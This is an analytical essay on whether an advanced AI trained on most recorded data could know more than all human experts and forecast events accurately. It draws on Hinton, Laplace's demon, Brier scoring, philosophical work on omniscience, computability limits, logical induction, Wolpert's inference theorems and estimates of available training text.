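# How much an advanced AI could know, and whether that would make its predictions accurate

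## The claim and the steps it rests on

Data are recorded observations or text. They become knowledge when a person or system has drawn a correct conclusion from them, on good grounds, and can use it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from more data than anyone could read in a lifetime. Some writers therefore think that a sufficiently advanced system with access to most of what humanity has recorded would know more than all human experts together, and so would predict events very accurately. They take the claim about knowledge from computer science and the claim about prediction, often without saying so, from an old idea in physics that anyone who knew enough about the present could calculate the future.

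The best-known version of the claim about knowledge comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk, he wrote that chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini "can learn thousands of times more than any one person". One person is a much lower bar than collective human expertise, meaning what experts know and can work out together, including through institutions and markets. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, on the website Keep the Future Human, defines superintelligence as a capability beyond what large collections of top human experts would have if combined. A superintelligence would therefore outdo the experts by definition, and the open question is whether anyone can build one.

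Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, claims that a system could infer a great deal from very little. In his story *That Alien Message*, in a passage that the blogger titotal quotes and examines, a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple has thought of general relativity by the third frame. Yudkowsky claims only that it would be considering the theory, perhaps ranked below Newton's, which is well short of knowing that the theory is true.

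In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that the claim about prediction rests on an assumption people seldom state, that the power of a superintelligence would be "practically unbounded". They describe three reasons for it. It would be suspicious if humans happened to be near the maximum possible intelligence. Machines already beat people at some tasks. And if the world is thoroughly regular, an intelligent enough agent could exploit that regularity in any domain. Heninger and Johnson reject the assumption because tiny uncertainties in chaotic systems grow until they swamp the forecast.

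None of these writers states the whole claim in one place. Its strongest version would be that a system with access to most recorded data would know almost everything on record, would know more than human experts collectively do, and would therefore forecast most of the events people care about with great accuracy.

### How a language model takes in data

Hinton has language models in mind. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. To train one, developers feed it existing text and have it assign a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over trillions of words. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website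 of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the reward depends on the logarithm of the probability the system gave to the truth. A model loses 0.69 points if it gave the correct word a probability of 50% and 4.6 points if it gave it 1%, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check.

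When training ends, the weights stop changing, so they contain nothing written afterwards. A model can still use newer or more obscure material if its developers let it search. It turns the user's question into a query, a search engine returns documents, and the surrounding software adds their text to the model's input. The answer then depends on both the weights and the documents.

A language model is thus a kind of forecaster from the start, though it predicts the next word of a text that somebody has already written.

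### Many copies, one set of weights

Hinton's argument begins with the fact that two digital computers can run exactly the same model, with identical weights. Two brains cannot, because what a brain learns depends on the peculiarities of its own tissue. A teacher therefore cannot copy knowledge into a pupil and has to rely on imitation, which Hinton calls "slow and painful".

Suppose developers load one model onto a thousand machines and give each machine different data. Each copy computes how its weights should change to learn from its data. The copies send one another these changes, average them weight by weight, and all apply the average. If *w* is a weight and Δᵢ is the change that copy *i* computes for it, each of the *n* copies changes that weight to *w* + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)/*n*. The copies are then identical again, and each carries the effect of the data from all thousand machines. They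 can repeat this process while unused data remain.

Copies of a model with a trillion connections share around a trillion bits, Hinton said on Alex Kantrowitz's podcast, in an extract that CEOInterviews published as *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. By comparison, a sentence passes roughly 100 bits from one person to another, according to an unofficial summary of one of his lectures, published on the site Stellar Moments. According to another summary there, he compared the copies to a thousand students who each take one university course, share weights as they go, and after a few years all know the content of a thousand courses.

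Developers routinely train large models in this way, but the student analogy makes the method sound better than it is. In the simplest version, where the copies average their updates after every step, the result is exactly what a single copy would have reached by reading all thousand batches before changing its weights. Sharing makes the model read faster but adds nothing to what the data contain, and a fact that only one copy read has a thousandth of the weight in that round's average. The abstract also gives no way of counting knowledge that would make "thousands of times" precise, and how much current models know has to be measured.

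Hinton also has a reason to expect an AI to do more than read quickly. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports his argument that a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that a doctor who had seen a thousand would miss. This step from more data to better insight is plausible for patterns that the records contain.

More recently, Hinton has argued that models can improve beyond what they read. At a conference in New York in May 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, he described a model that reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another. The contradiction can serve as a training signal, so language models, he said, "can get hugely smarter without a lot more data". This works best in mathematics, where a system can invent conjectures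 and test them itself. Elsewhere, a contradiction is a sign that some belief is false but doesn't show which one, and a set of beliefs about next year's election can be consistent and still be wrong.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the same talk. He mainly objected to Hinton's description of AI systems as "beings", but according to Lichtenberg's summary he also argued that these systems memorise the internet, whereas people build mental models from experience. If AI systems only memorised, that would also be a reason to doubt the step from data to knowledge. But the talk gave an example of an AI that had just solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems with a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply, which is hard to explain by memorisation alone.

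### Laplace's three demands

The claim about prediction is much older. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902), the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and could analyse it all. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes". Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon.

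Laplace's model was astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one comet and announced its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace writes that observation verified this. (The comet in fact came round in the middle of March, so even this showpiece was some weeks out.)

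Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, distinguish three things the demon needs to predict a system's future. Suppose the system starts in state *x*₀, and let φₜ be the rule that carries any state to the one it reaches after time *t*, so that the future state is φₜ(*x*₀). The demon needs complete data, meaning the true *x*₀; exact laws, meaning the true φₜ; and unlimited calculation, meaning the power to work out φₜ(*x*) for every *x* and *t* arbitrarily fast. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), Neil Lawrence arrives at the same requirements and wonders whether proving any one of them out of reach would yield an impossibility theorem for demon-like intelligences, but he does not know the answer.

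Lawrence also thinks readers have mistaken Laplace's purpose. Within two pages of the famous passage, Laplace adds that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance. In Lawrence's reading, Laplace uses the demon to explain why people need probability: they will always remain "infinitely removed" from such a vast intelligence.

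In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that those who fear AI confuse a future AI with Laplace's demon. He writes that "devouring the information on the Internet will not confer omniscience", since data are finite and the universe of knowledge is infinite. The point about infinity is weaker than it seems, because a forecaster needs only the facts that bear on the event. Halley predicted the return of a comet from three old sightings. Pinker's argument about time is stronger. People and machines gain knowledge by testing explanations against the world, one domain at a time, and faster chips do not make the events in that domain happen sooner.

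The sociologist Matthew Salganik goes further in a course note, *Killing Laplace's Demon* (2024). He grants the demon for the sake of argument but calls it irrelevant, because nobody is anywhere near perfect data, perfect laws or infinite computing power. He is surely right about that, but a system could fall far short of the demon and still forecast better than every human expert. His objection therefore refutes the claim that an AI's predictions would be perfectly accurate, but not the claim that they would be very accurate. Judging that weaker claim requires a way to measure how accurate a forecast is.

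### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is a probability that someone gives to an event before anyone knows its outcome. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For *N* forecasts *f*ᵢ with outcomes *o*ᵢ, the score is (1/*N*) Σ(*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)². Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

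An example from Laplace shows how knowledge changes a forecast. Of three urns, A, B and C, one contains only black balls and the other two only white. Somebody is about to draw a ball from C. A person who knows nothing more should give a probability of one third that the ball is black. A person who has seen that A is white should say one half, and a person who has seen that both A and B are white can be certain that it is black. Three people now play the game three times, with the black balls in a different urn each time. Each cell gives the person's forecast of a black ball from C, followed by the squared gap.

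| Urn with the black balls | Has seen no urn | Has looked into A | Has looked into A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3; 0.111 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |
| B | 1/3; 0.111 | 1/2; 0.25 | 0; 0 |
| C | 1/3; 0.444 | 1/2; 0.25 | 1; 0 |
| Brier score | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0 |

Knowledge lowers the score overall, but not every time. When the black balls are in B, the person who has looked into A does worse than the person who has seen nothing, so a single outcome is poor evidence of who knew more.

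All three people are also well calibrated, which means that their stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% happen 70% of the time. The person who has seen no urn gives black a probability of one third in each of three rounds, and the ball is black in one of them. That person states the odds correctly but can't help anyone predict which round it will be.

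### Five premises

With these terms the argument from data to foresight comes apart into five premises:

1. The system can reach the data that bear on the events in question.
2. It turns those data into knowledge beyond that of all human experts together.
3. The additional knowledge makes its forecasts more accurate.
4. The system knows how far to trust its own forecasts.
5. The events that matter to people are predictable enough.

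The full conclusion needs all five premises, so it can be much less likely than any one of them. Laplace gives the example of a story passed through twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten. The chance that it arrives intact is below one in eight. Similarly, someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole argument about 33%. However, the premises can be partly true. A system that can reach half the relevant data may still forecast well, and a partial failure weakens the conclusion without refuting it.

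Each premise can also fail on its own. Suppose Hinton's doctor is now a machine that forecasts which patients will survive an illness for five years, when half of them do. If hospitals don't share their records, or nobody ran the blood test that would have shown who would survive, the machine lacks the data it needs, however well it would have used them. If it has the records, it may still repeat the textbook, including its mistakes, or store two findings from separate specialties without connecting them. It would then know no more than the experts do, despite having the data.

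It is harder to believe that knowledge can fail to improve a forecast, but Frigg and colleagues describe such a case. They imagine two apprentices of the demon who forecast the density of fish in a pond, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both have the same slightly blurred observations and unlimited computing power. The senior apprentice has the true law of the population, while the junior has a law whose one-week predictions never differ from the true law's by more than 0.005. In a simulation with 1,024 possible starting points, their probabilities roughly agreed after two weeks and after four. After eight weeks they had practically no overlap, and the junior apprentice gave a high probability to outcomes that did not happen. Frigg and colleagues call such forecasts "worse than useless". The pond is a simplified model and this was one starting state, but the senior apprentice's probabilities stayed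 informative throughout, so the small error in the junior's law caused the failure, rather than the blurred observations or the population's dynamics.

Knowledge can improve a machine's forecasts and still leave its stated probabilities unreliable. Suppose that the medical machine sorts patients into two equal groups, of which 70% and 30% survive, but announces 85% and 15%. Its Brier score is about 0.23, better than the 0.25 of a doctor who says 50% for everyone, but accurate figures of 70% and 30% would have scored 0.21. If the machine had announced 90% and 10%, it would have scored no better than the doctor, and a patient who chose a treatment because of the 90% figure would have relied on a number 20 points too high.

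Finally, survival may depend on things that no record yet contains, such as an infection the patient will catch in three years. The machine could then have every relevant document, know more than all the specialists, gain a little accuracy from each new fact and report its probabilities honestly, and still be unable to do better than giving 55% for half of the patients and 45% for the other half. Its score would be 0.2475.

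## What omniscience would require

A machine that knew everything would do better than 0.2475 on its patients. Philosophers of religion have worked out what "knowing everything" would mean, because they usually count omniscience among the attributes of God. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Omniscience*, Edward Wierenga starts from the standard definition. Someone is omniscient if, for every true proposition *p*, they know *p*. (A proposition is what a statement asserts, so an English sentence and its German translation express the same one.)

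Some philosophers add that an omniscient being must also know which propositions are false, and others that it must believe no falsehoods. Wierenga argues that knowing every truth already guarantees both. If it is false that Paris is in Spain, then it is true that this is false, and an omniscient being knows that truth and so can't also believe that Paris is in Spain. But this last step assumes that nobody can believe both a proposition and its denial. A language model trained on texts that contradict each other may assert something in reply to one question and deny it in reply to the next, so such a system could know every truth and still believe some falsehoods.

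Norman Kretzmann raised another problem in 1966. Suppose that Jones, who has lost his memory and does not know where he is, reads in a newspaper that Jones is in hospital. He now knows that Jones is in hospital but not that he himself is. Kretzmann argued that when Jones finds out, he learns something that nobody else can know. Similarly, someone could know what happens on every date without knowing today's date. Wierenga responds by defining omniscience relative to standpoints. An omniscient being must know what is true from each person's standpoint at each moment, and must also know, from its own standpoint, whatever is true there. A language model that has not been told the date can fail the last condition. It may know a great deal about 2025 without knowing that 2025 is over.

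### The sea battle

Whether omniscience covers the future depends on whether statements about the future are true yet. Aristotle raised the question in chapter 9 of *On Interpretation*. Suppose somebody says today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. If the statement is already true, it seems that nothing anyone does tonight can prevent the battle, and if it is already false, nothing can bring one about. Yet the admirals' deliberation seems to affect whether they fight. On the traditional reading, which scholars still dispute, Aristotle concluded that it is true today that there either will or will not be a battle, but that neither alternative is true yet. On this view, an omniscient being would not need to know whether the battle will happen, because there is not yet a truth about it to know.

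Thomas Aquinas identified a weak step in a similar argument for that conclusion, one about God's foreknowledge. It is necessarily true that if God knows there will be a battle, there will be one. It doesn't follow that the battle is necessary, since God can know things that might have been otherwise. Similarly, a statement about tomorrow could be true today simply because the admirals will choose to fight. In a harder version of the argument, God's belief is already a fact about the past, which nobody can now change. Wierenga finds none of the replies to this version entirely convincing.

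According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perhaps the most popular response in recent years has been to accept the argument and restrict omniscience. Peter Geach held that there is no future to know apart from "present trends and tendencies". Richard Swinburne excludes future free actions from what an omniscient being must know. T. J. Mawson recommends that believers who place God in time say that God suspends judgement about what will happen and knows only the probabilities of different futures. If a battle had a 70% chance of happening, such a God would forecast it at 70%, and no one could make a better forecast.

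A machine is in Mawson's position whichever side is right about truth, because it has to infer whether the fleets will fight tomorrow from things that exist today. Even if it is already true that they will fight, there may be nothing in the records, the ships or the admirals' heads that reveals it.

### Grim's argument and Plantinga's reply

The standard definition also speaks of *every* true proposition. Patrick Grim, in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* (1988), used a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor to argue that no set could contain them all. The argument runs as follows:

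1. Suppose there is a set *T* that contains every truth.
2. *T* has subsets, which are all the collections that one can form from its members.
3. Pick one truth, *t*₁. For each subset there is a further truth, namely that *t*₁ belongs to it or that *t*₁ does not. Different subsets give different truths, so there are at least as many truths as subsets.
4. By Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than members.
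5. There are therefore more truths than *T* has members. *T* leaves some out, which contradicts line 1.
6. Whatever an omniscient being knew would make up a set of all truths. So there is no omniscient being.

Line 4 is easy to check for small sets. Three truths form eight subsets (counting the empty one and the whole set), so line 3 yields eight truths, and a set of three must omit at least five of them. Cantor proved it for infinite sets as well. Suppose every member *t* of a set is paired with a subset *f*(*t*), and no subset is left over. Let *D* be the subset of all members *t* that do not belong to *f*(*t*). Since no subset is left over, *D* is *f*(*d*) for some member *d*. If *d* belongs to *D*, then by the definition of *D* it does not belong to *f*(*d*), which is *D*. If *d* does not belong to *D*, it meets the condition for belonging. Both cases are contradictory, so every pairing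 leaves a subset over. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

Alvin Plantinga replied to Grim in an exchange of letters published as *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993). He was inclined to accept that there is no set of all truths, but he rejected line 6. He argued that the statement "every proposition is either true or not true" makes sense even though no set contains every proposition, so he saw no reason why knowing every truth should require a set of truths.

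Grim replied that logicians standardly explain the word "every" by reference to a set of things it ranges over, so a defender of omniscience needs another explanation. He could also restate the argument without sets. If a property supposedly belongs to all truths and only to truths, the things that have it can be paired with properties. Any such pairing leaves out a diagonal property, which belongs to exactly those things that lack the property paired with them. Each property gives rise to its own truth, so there are again more truths than things with the original property.

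Plantinga then denied that the diagonal property exists. He wrote that when premises together lead to a contradiction, one should give up the least plausible, and he was much surer that some propositions are about all propositions than he was of the complicated premise that this property exists. Grim objected that Plantinga had no general rule for which diagonals to reject. He added that even if the phrase meant to name a property names only a "condition", there will still be a truth for every condition, so the argument can start again.

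Plantinga's last objection was that the argument undermines itself. Its natural conclusion is that no proposition is about all propositions, but that conclusion is itself a proposition about all propositions. Some of its premises are too, so if the argument were sound, those premises would not exist. Grim called this "a beautiful and deep piece of work" and retreated to a more modest position. He no longer asserted a general conclusion, but said he could raise problems for each particular candidate for omniscience that anyone proposed. Plantinga replied that the premises of those particular arguments also presuppose propositions about all propositions, and the two did not reach agreement. Lembke (2012) sides with Plantinga. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, also rejects Grim's argument, on the ground that being a truth is not the kind of property that divides the world into countable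 items.

If an author can't state his argument's conclusion without contradicting himself, the argument is a weak basis for calling omniscience impossible. Both men came close to agreeing that no set contains all truths, but this has little bearing on machines. A machine's memory is finite, and the truths of simple addition alone are infinite in number, so no machine could store every truth anyway. It doesn't need to, just as a pocket calculator doesn't need a list of sums because it produces each one on demand. Philosophers similarly distinguish knowledge that someone has in mind from knowledge that they could call up. The relevant measure for a machine is how much it could work out on demand from the facts it has.

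### Knowing everything that follows

A reasoner is logically omniscient if it knows every consequence of what it knows. People are far from logically omniscient. For example, many people know the rules of chess, which determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows whether White can.

No machine can be logically omniscient either, partly because some kinds of questions have no general method for answering them. Suppose a program could determine whether any given program, run on any given input, eventually stops or runs forever. Someone could then write a second program that takes a program's text and uses the first program to check whether that program stops when run on its own text. If the answer is yes, the second program runs forever; if the answer is no, it stops. Run on its own text, the second program would therefore stop if it runs forever and run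 forever if it stops. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. Computer scientists call this result the halting theorem.

The halting theorem, which shows that no machine can tell for every program whether it will stop, also limits what a machine can know about the consequences of axioms. If a program stops, the basic axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove it, because the proof can list the program's steps. A machine that could tell, for every statement, whether it follows from those axioms could therefore also tell which programs stop, provided that the axioms prove nothing false about programs. No such machine can exist. A machine can list the consequences of the axioms one after another, but if a statement has not appeared after a billion years, the machine cannot in general know whether it ever will.

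The other reason is that some answers take too long to compute. Chess is finite, so a machine could in principle solve it by working through every position. But there are more than 10⁴⁰ positions, and checking a billion billion of them a second would take over 10¹⁴ years. Someone may find a shortcut for the ordinary board. For chess on larger and larger boards, though, the computing time of any method provably grows faster than any fixed power of the board's width. Better hardware would let a machine solve chess on larger boards, but some boards would always be too large.

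The ordinary theory of probability assumes logical omniscience, which is awkward for anyone who wants to assign probabilities. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that the theory requires a reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic to give probability 1 to the correct output of every computation that ever finishes. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the absurdity of this in *Logical Induction* with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The theory forbids giving a consequence a lower probability than the statement it follows from, so a perfectly rational reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it.

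*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, offers a replacement based on an imagined market, where a share in a mathematical claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The prices are the reasoner's probabilities, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A theorem prover slowly releases results as trading goes on. The traders are computer programs, and the time each one takes to choose its trades can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days the market has been open. A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition.

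Suppose an inductor kept pricing claims of the form "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, for very large *n*. If there is no quick way to predict such digits, about one claim in ten will turn out to be true. A trader who sold every share at 30 cents would pay out 10 cents on average and earn 20, so the trader's profits would grow without limit. An inductor's prices can't allow unlimited profit, so they must settle near 10 cents, long before anyone has calculated the digits. By the same reasoning, if a program only produces outputs in a certain range, the inductor learns to assign this a high probability without running every case.

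If a market paid out only on proofs, its prices would measure the chance that somebody proves a claim, not the chance that the claim is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how Garrabrant's framework avoids this. The framework values shares by considering all the ways of labelling claims true or false that obey the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not". A claim that nobody can ever prove or refute can then keep a price strictly between $0 and $1, and the prices of a claim and its denial still add up to $1.

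Logical induction shows that a reasoner can hold sensible and improving probabilities without being logically omniscient. But the algorithm uses computing power inefficiently, and most of its guarantees apply only after an extremely long time, so it does not show that any machine will have good probabilities by a given date. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

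### A predictor inside the world it predicts

A machine that forecasts the world is also part of it. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) uses only this fact to derive limits on what the machine can infer, and these limits hold whatever the laws of physics are.

A device has a setup, which includes its program, its data and the question somebody puts to it, and a conclusion, which is either yes or no. Both depend on which possible history of the universe is the actual one, because the device exists within it. For example, in Wolpert's terms, the device infers the winner of next year's election if, for each possible winner, there is a setup that makes it answer correctly whether that candidate wins. Its answer must be correct in every history that the laws of physics allow and that contains that setup.

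Wolpert proves that for any device there is a yes-or-no question whose answer it cannot infer. Suppose the device is asked whether its answer to this very question will be no. Either answer would be wrong. Wolpert also gives a physical version. Consider all possible states of the universe at noon in which the device's screen shows "yes". In Laplace's clockwork universe, the laws of physics carry those states forward to a definite set of states at midnight, which Wolpert calls *H*. The device must show at noon whether the universe at midnight will lie outside *H*. Either answer is wrong, because the universe will be inside *H* if the screen shows "yes" and outside it if the screen shows "no". More data, faster calculation, or even writing the correct answer into the device's memory would not help. Wolpert concludes that "in a limited sense" Laplace was wrong, even about a universe without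 chaos or quantum mechanics.

Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. At most one of two distinguishable devices can infer the other's conclusion. To see why, suppose that each could infer the other's. The first would have a setup that makes its answer match the second's, so that *Y*₁ = *Y*₂ (counting yes as 1 and no as −1). The second would have a setup that makes its answer the opposite of the first's, so that *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁. Since the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur together, and then *Y*₁ = −*Y*₁, which is impossible. A stronger theorem concerns emulation, which means predicting what another device would conclude from any setup it might have. No two devices can emulate each other, so a universe contains at most one device that can emulate all the rest. Wolpert jokingly calls these results a "monotheism theorem".

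Wolpert also considers a version with probabilities, in which two devices have two setups each and all four combinations are equally likely. If accuracy is measured on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss, the product of their accuracies in inferring each other cannot exceed 1/4. Both could reach 1/2, for example, but they could not both reach 0.6.

These theorems assume very little about physics, but they set a demanding standard of success. Inference means a guarantee of being right, which Wolpert calls a worst-case definition. A machine that was right about every election, harvest and storm would still count as fallible if it failed on one contrived question about its own screen. Less contrived cases arise when people react to a published forecast. Wolpert notes that the limits often don't matter, because people want to know about particular things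 rather than everything. He also proves that for any single matter, there is some device that can infer it. This is only slightly encouraging, because the device is a mathematical object and the proof gives no reason to think that anyone could build it.

### Three kinds of near-omniscience

The argument that enough data would produce foresight requires only a system that knows almost everything within some range, not one that knows every truth. People easily confuse three such ranges.

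A system might hold every fact recorded up to a given date, because those records are finite. Even an archive that couldn't answer any questions could do this. Grim's argument would show only that there are truths outside the records, and the system doesn't need to know those. The halting theorem is no obstacle either, because the system doesn't need to work out what follows from the records. The cutoff date is necessary because a machine that also had to record each of its own latest entries would never finish.

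A system might instead be able to answer whatever any expert could answer. Experts are finite and physical too, and they can't solve the halting problem. Unless brains can do something that no computer can, a possible machine could answer any question that an expert can. Wolpert's result leaves one small exception. A person who looks at the machine's screen can report whether it is showing "no", but the machine itself isn't guaranteed to answer that question correctly. A claim of this kind of near-omniscience should therefore exclude questions about the machine's own answers, which would weaken the claim very little. Such a machine might still fail to answer questions that experts can answer only by pooling their knowledge.

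Finally, a system might predict whatever is predictable, by giving every event the best probability that the obtainable information supports. Wolpert's self-defeating questions are not counterexamples, because the device could not have predicted its answer to them. But if an event counts as predictable whenever its outcome follows from known facts, however long the derivation, then predicting everything predictable requires logical omniscience, which no machine could have. The idea is coherent for real machines only if "predictable" means predictable with information and computing power that a forecaster could actually have. A system that achieved this would not necessarily be accurate. If nobody can obtain any information about how a fair coin will land, the system could only give heads a 50% probability, as anyone else would.

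## What has been recorded and what a machine can reach

A machine can use an event in a forecast only if somebody has recorded it, put the record into digital form and let the machine read it before the forecast is due. Some information is lost at each of these steps.

The largest loss probably comes at the first step. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about 0.8 of an English word. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024. If eight billion people each speak roughly 10,000 words a day, which is a guess, they say the equivalent of about 36,000 trillion tokens a year. The uploaded text would then equal around 1% of what people say, and much of what happens involves no words.

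Machines record far more than people write. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that the world creates, captures or copies 33 billion terabytes of data a year, though that counts every copy of the same film. At four bytes per token, the text uploaded in a year takes up at most 2,000 terabytes, less than a ten-millionth as much.

Older records are often still on paper. Google counted about 130 million different books in 2010 and said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million. Letters, ledgers and case files are harder to count, and a smaller share of them is probably online.

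Digital records may be closed to a machine too. About 79% of large news sites now block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, according to Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026). Some owners sell access instead, including Reddit, which receives about $60 million a year for its users' discussions. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes the web as turning into a market where access to information depends on conditions. Losing access to news sites hurts a forecaster more than their share of the web's text suggests, because a news report is often the first public record of an event.

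The record also has to be current. A model that searches the web can read this morning's news, but it can't retrieve a death rate that no statistical office has compiled yet. Old web pages also disappear, at a rate of 2% to 16% a year in the estimates that Villalobos and colleagues collected.

### The stock of public text

Villalobos and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research institute Epoch AI, wanted to know when AI developers would run out of text. They estimated the size of the web from Google's index and the average length of a page, then checked the result against a second estimate based on the number of people online and how much each writes.

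| Text | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole web, including pages that search engines can't see | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Largest training sets in 2024 | 10 to 15 | |

Villalobos and colleagues judged that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text was worth training on, based on experiments in which developers filtered it. They also estimated that training on the same text several times was worth as much as having three to five times more text. For example, keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens and multiplying by three gives 306 trillion. In their summary, they put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens.

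Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a training set of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to about 330 trillion by 2028. This is roughly why the median forecast was that a single training run would use the entire stock that year, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

In 2022 the same group estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text and that developers would reach the limit sooner, around 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that the group moved the date later partly because developers had learned to get more out of their data, including by training on it repeatedly. According to Data Stewards, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still mentions projections of 2026 to 2032 and a worry about "peak data". Villalobos and colleagues gave the same range in 2024, so this is probably their forecast again and not a separate one.

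These forecasts support the claim that an AI could reach most recorded data, because a model trained on the whole stock of text would have read nearly everything worth reading on the public web. People usually see the forecasts as bad news for AI, since a developer who has used all the text can't improve a model by adding more.

Token counts measure the volume of text, not how much information it contains. If the world's 130 million books average 100,000 words each, they come to about 16 trillion tokens, or 3% of the indexed web, so a machine could miss every book and still have read 97% as much. Reading more text also doesn't always add much information. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Timothy B. Lee describes a physics student who has reached the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks and would learn little from another 180.

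### Machine-written text and private records

Developers can also have models write new training text, known as synthetic data. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day by 2024. At that rate, they would produce more text in a year than the largest training sets then contained. Synthetic data work well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the results. For ordinary prose, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that synthetic text has to stay grounded in a human source. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe for training a model entirely on synthetic text.

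Even if such recipes succeed, they don't add new information about the world. Rewriting a document in ten ways may help a model absorb its contents, but if no report states how many soldiers crossed a border, no paraphrase of the reports will either. The same applies to the machine-written articles already on the web. ECO's *Os dados são o novo petróleo. Estará o poço a secar?* reports an estimate by the consultancy Graphite that these outnumbered human-written articles by November 2024. Ten articles that restate one news story provide no more evidence than the original, even though they look like ten separate sources.

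Private records contain new observations. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding this to the indexed web would postpone the shortage of training text by only about a year and a half, because demand more than doubles every year. They also doubt that developers could use much of it, because training on private messages would gravely violate people's privacy, much of the text is of poor quality, and rival companies own different parts of it.

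A trade in companies' internal records has nevertheless grown quickly. In August 2026 Google paid $10 million for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The airline's flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds. Mynet's *İnternetteki veri azalınca gözler şirket içi yazışmalara çevrildi* reports that one data broker told The Information its turnover had grown from about $30 million last year to at least $100 million this year.

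Buyers want records of how people do their jobs, so that AI systems can learn to do those jobs too. They can't be after volume, because even at 200 words each, Spirit's 600 million messages would amount to about 150 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the stock of public text. No company has published a test that compares such records with the alternatives, so it is unclear how much they help.

These sales also come too late for a forecaster. Spirit's emails would have been excellent evidence of whether the airline would fail, but they came up for sale because it had failed.

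### Knowledge that never reaches an archive

A machine that could read every private database would still miss whatever people know but never write down. The economist Friedrich Hayek described one kind of unwritten knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that experts may hold most scientific knowledge, but almost everyone has some advantage over everyone else in knowing "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. This kind of knowledge is scattered and quickly goes out of date.

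Hayek concluded that no central planner could collect the scattered knowledge an economy depends on, and that prices coordinate people's decisions instead. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. In an essay for Understanding AI, Lee applies this to superintelligence, arguing that much economically important knowledge is held in the brains and private databases of millions of people and organisations, and that more computing power does not make it accessible.

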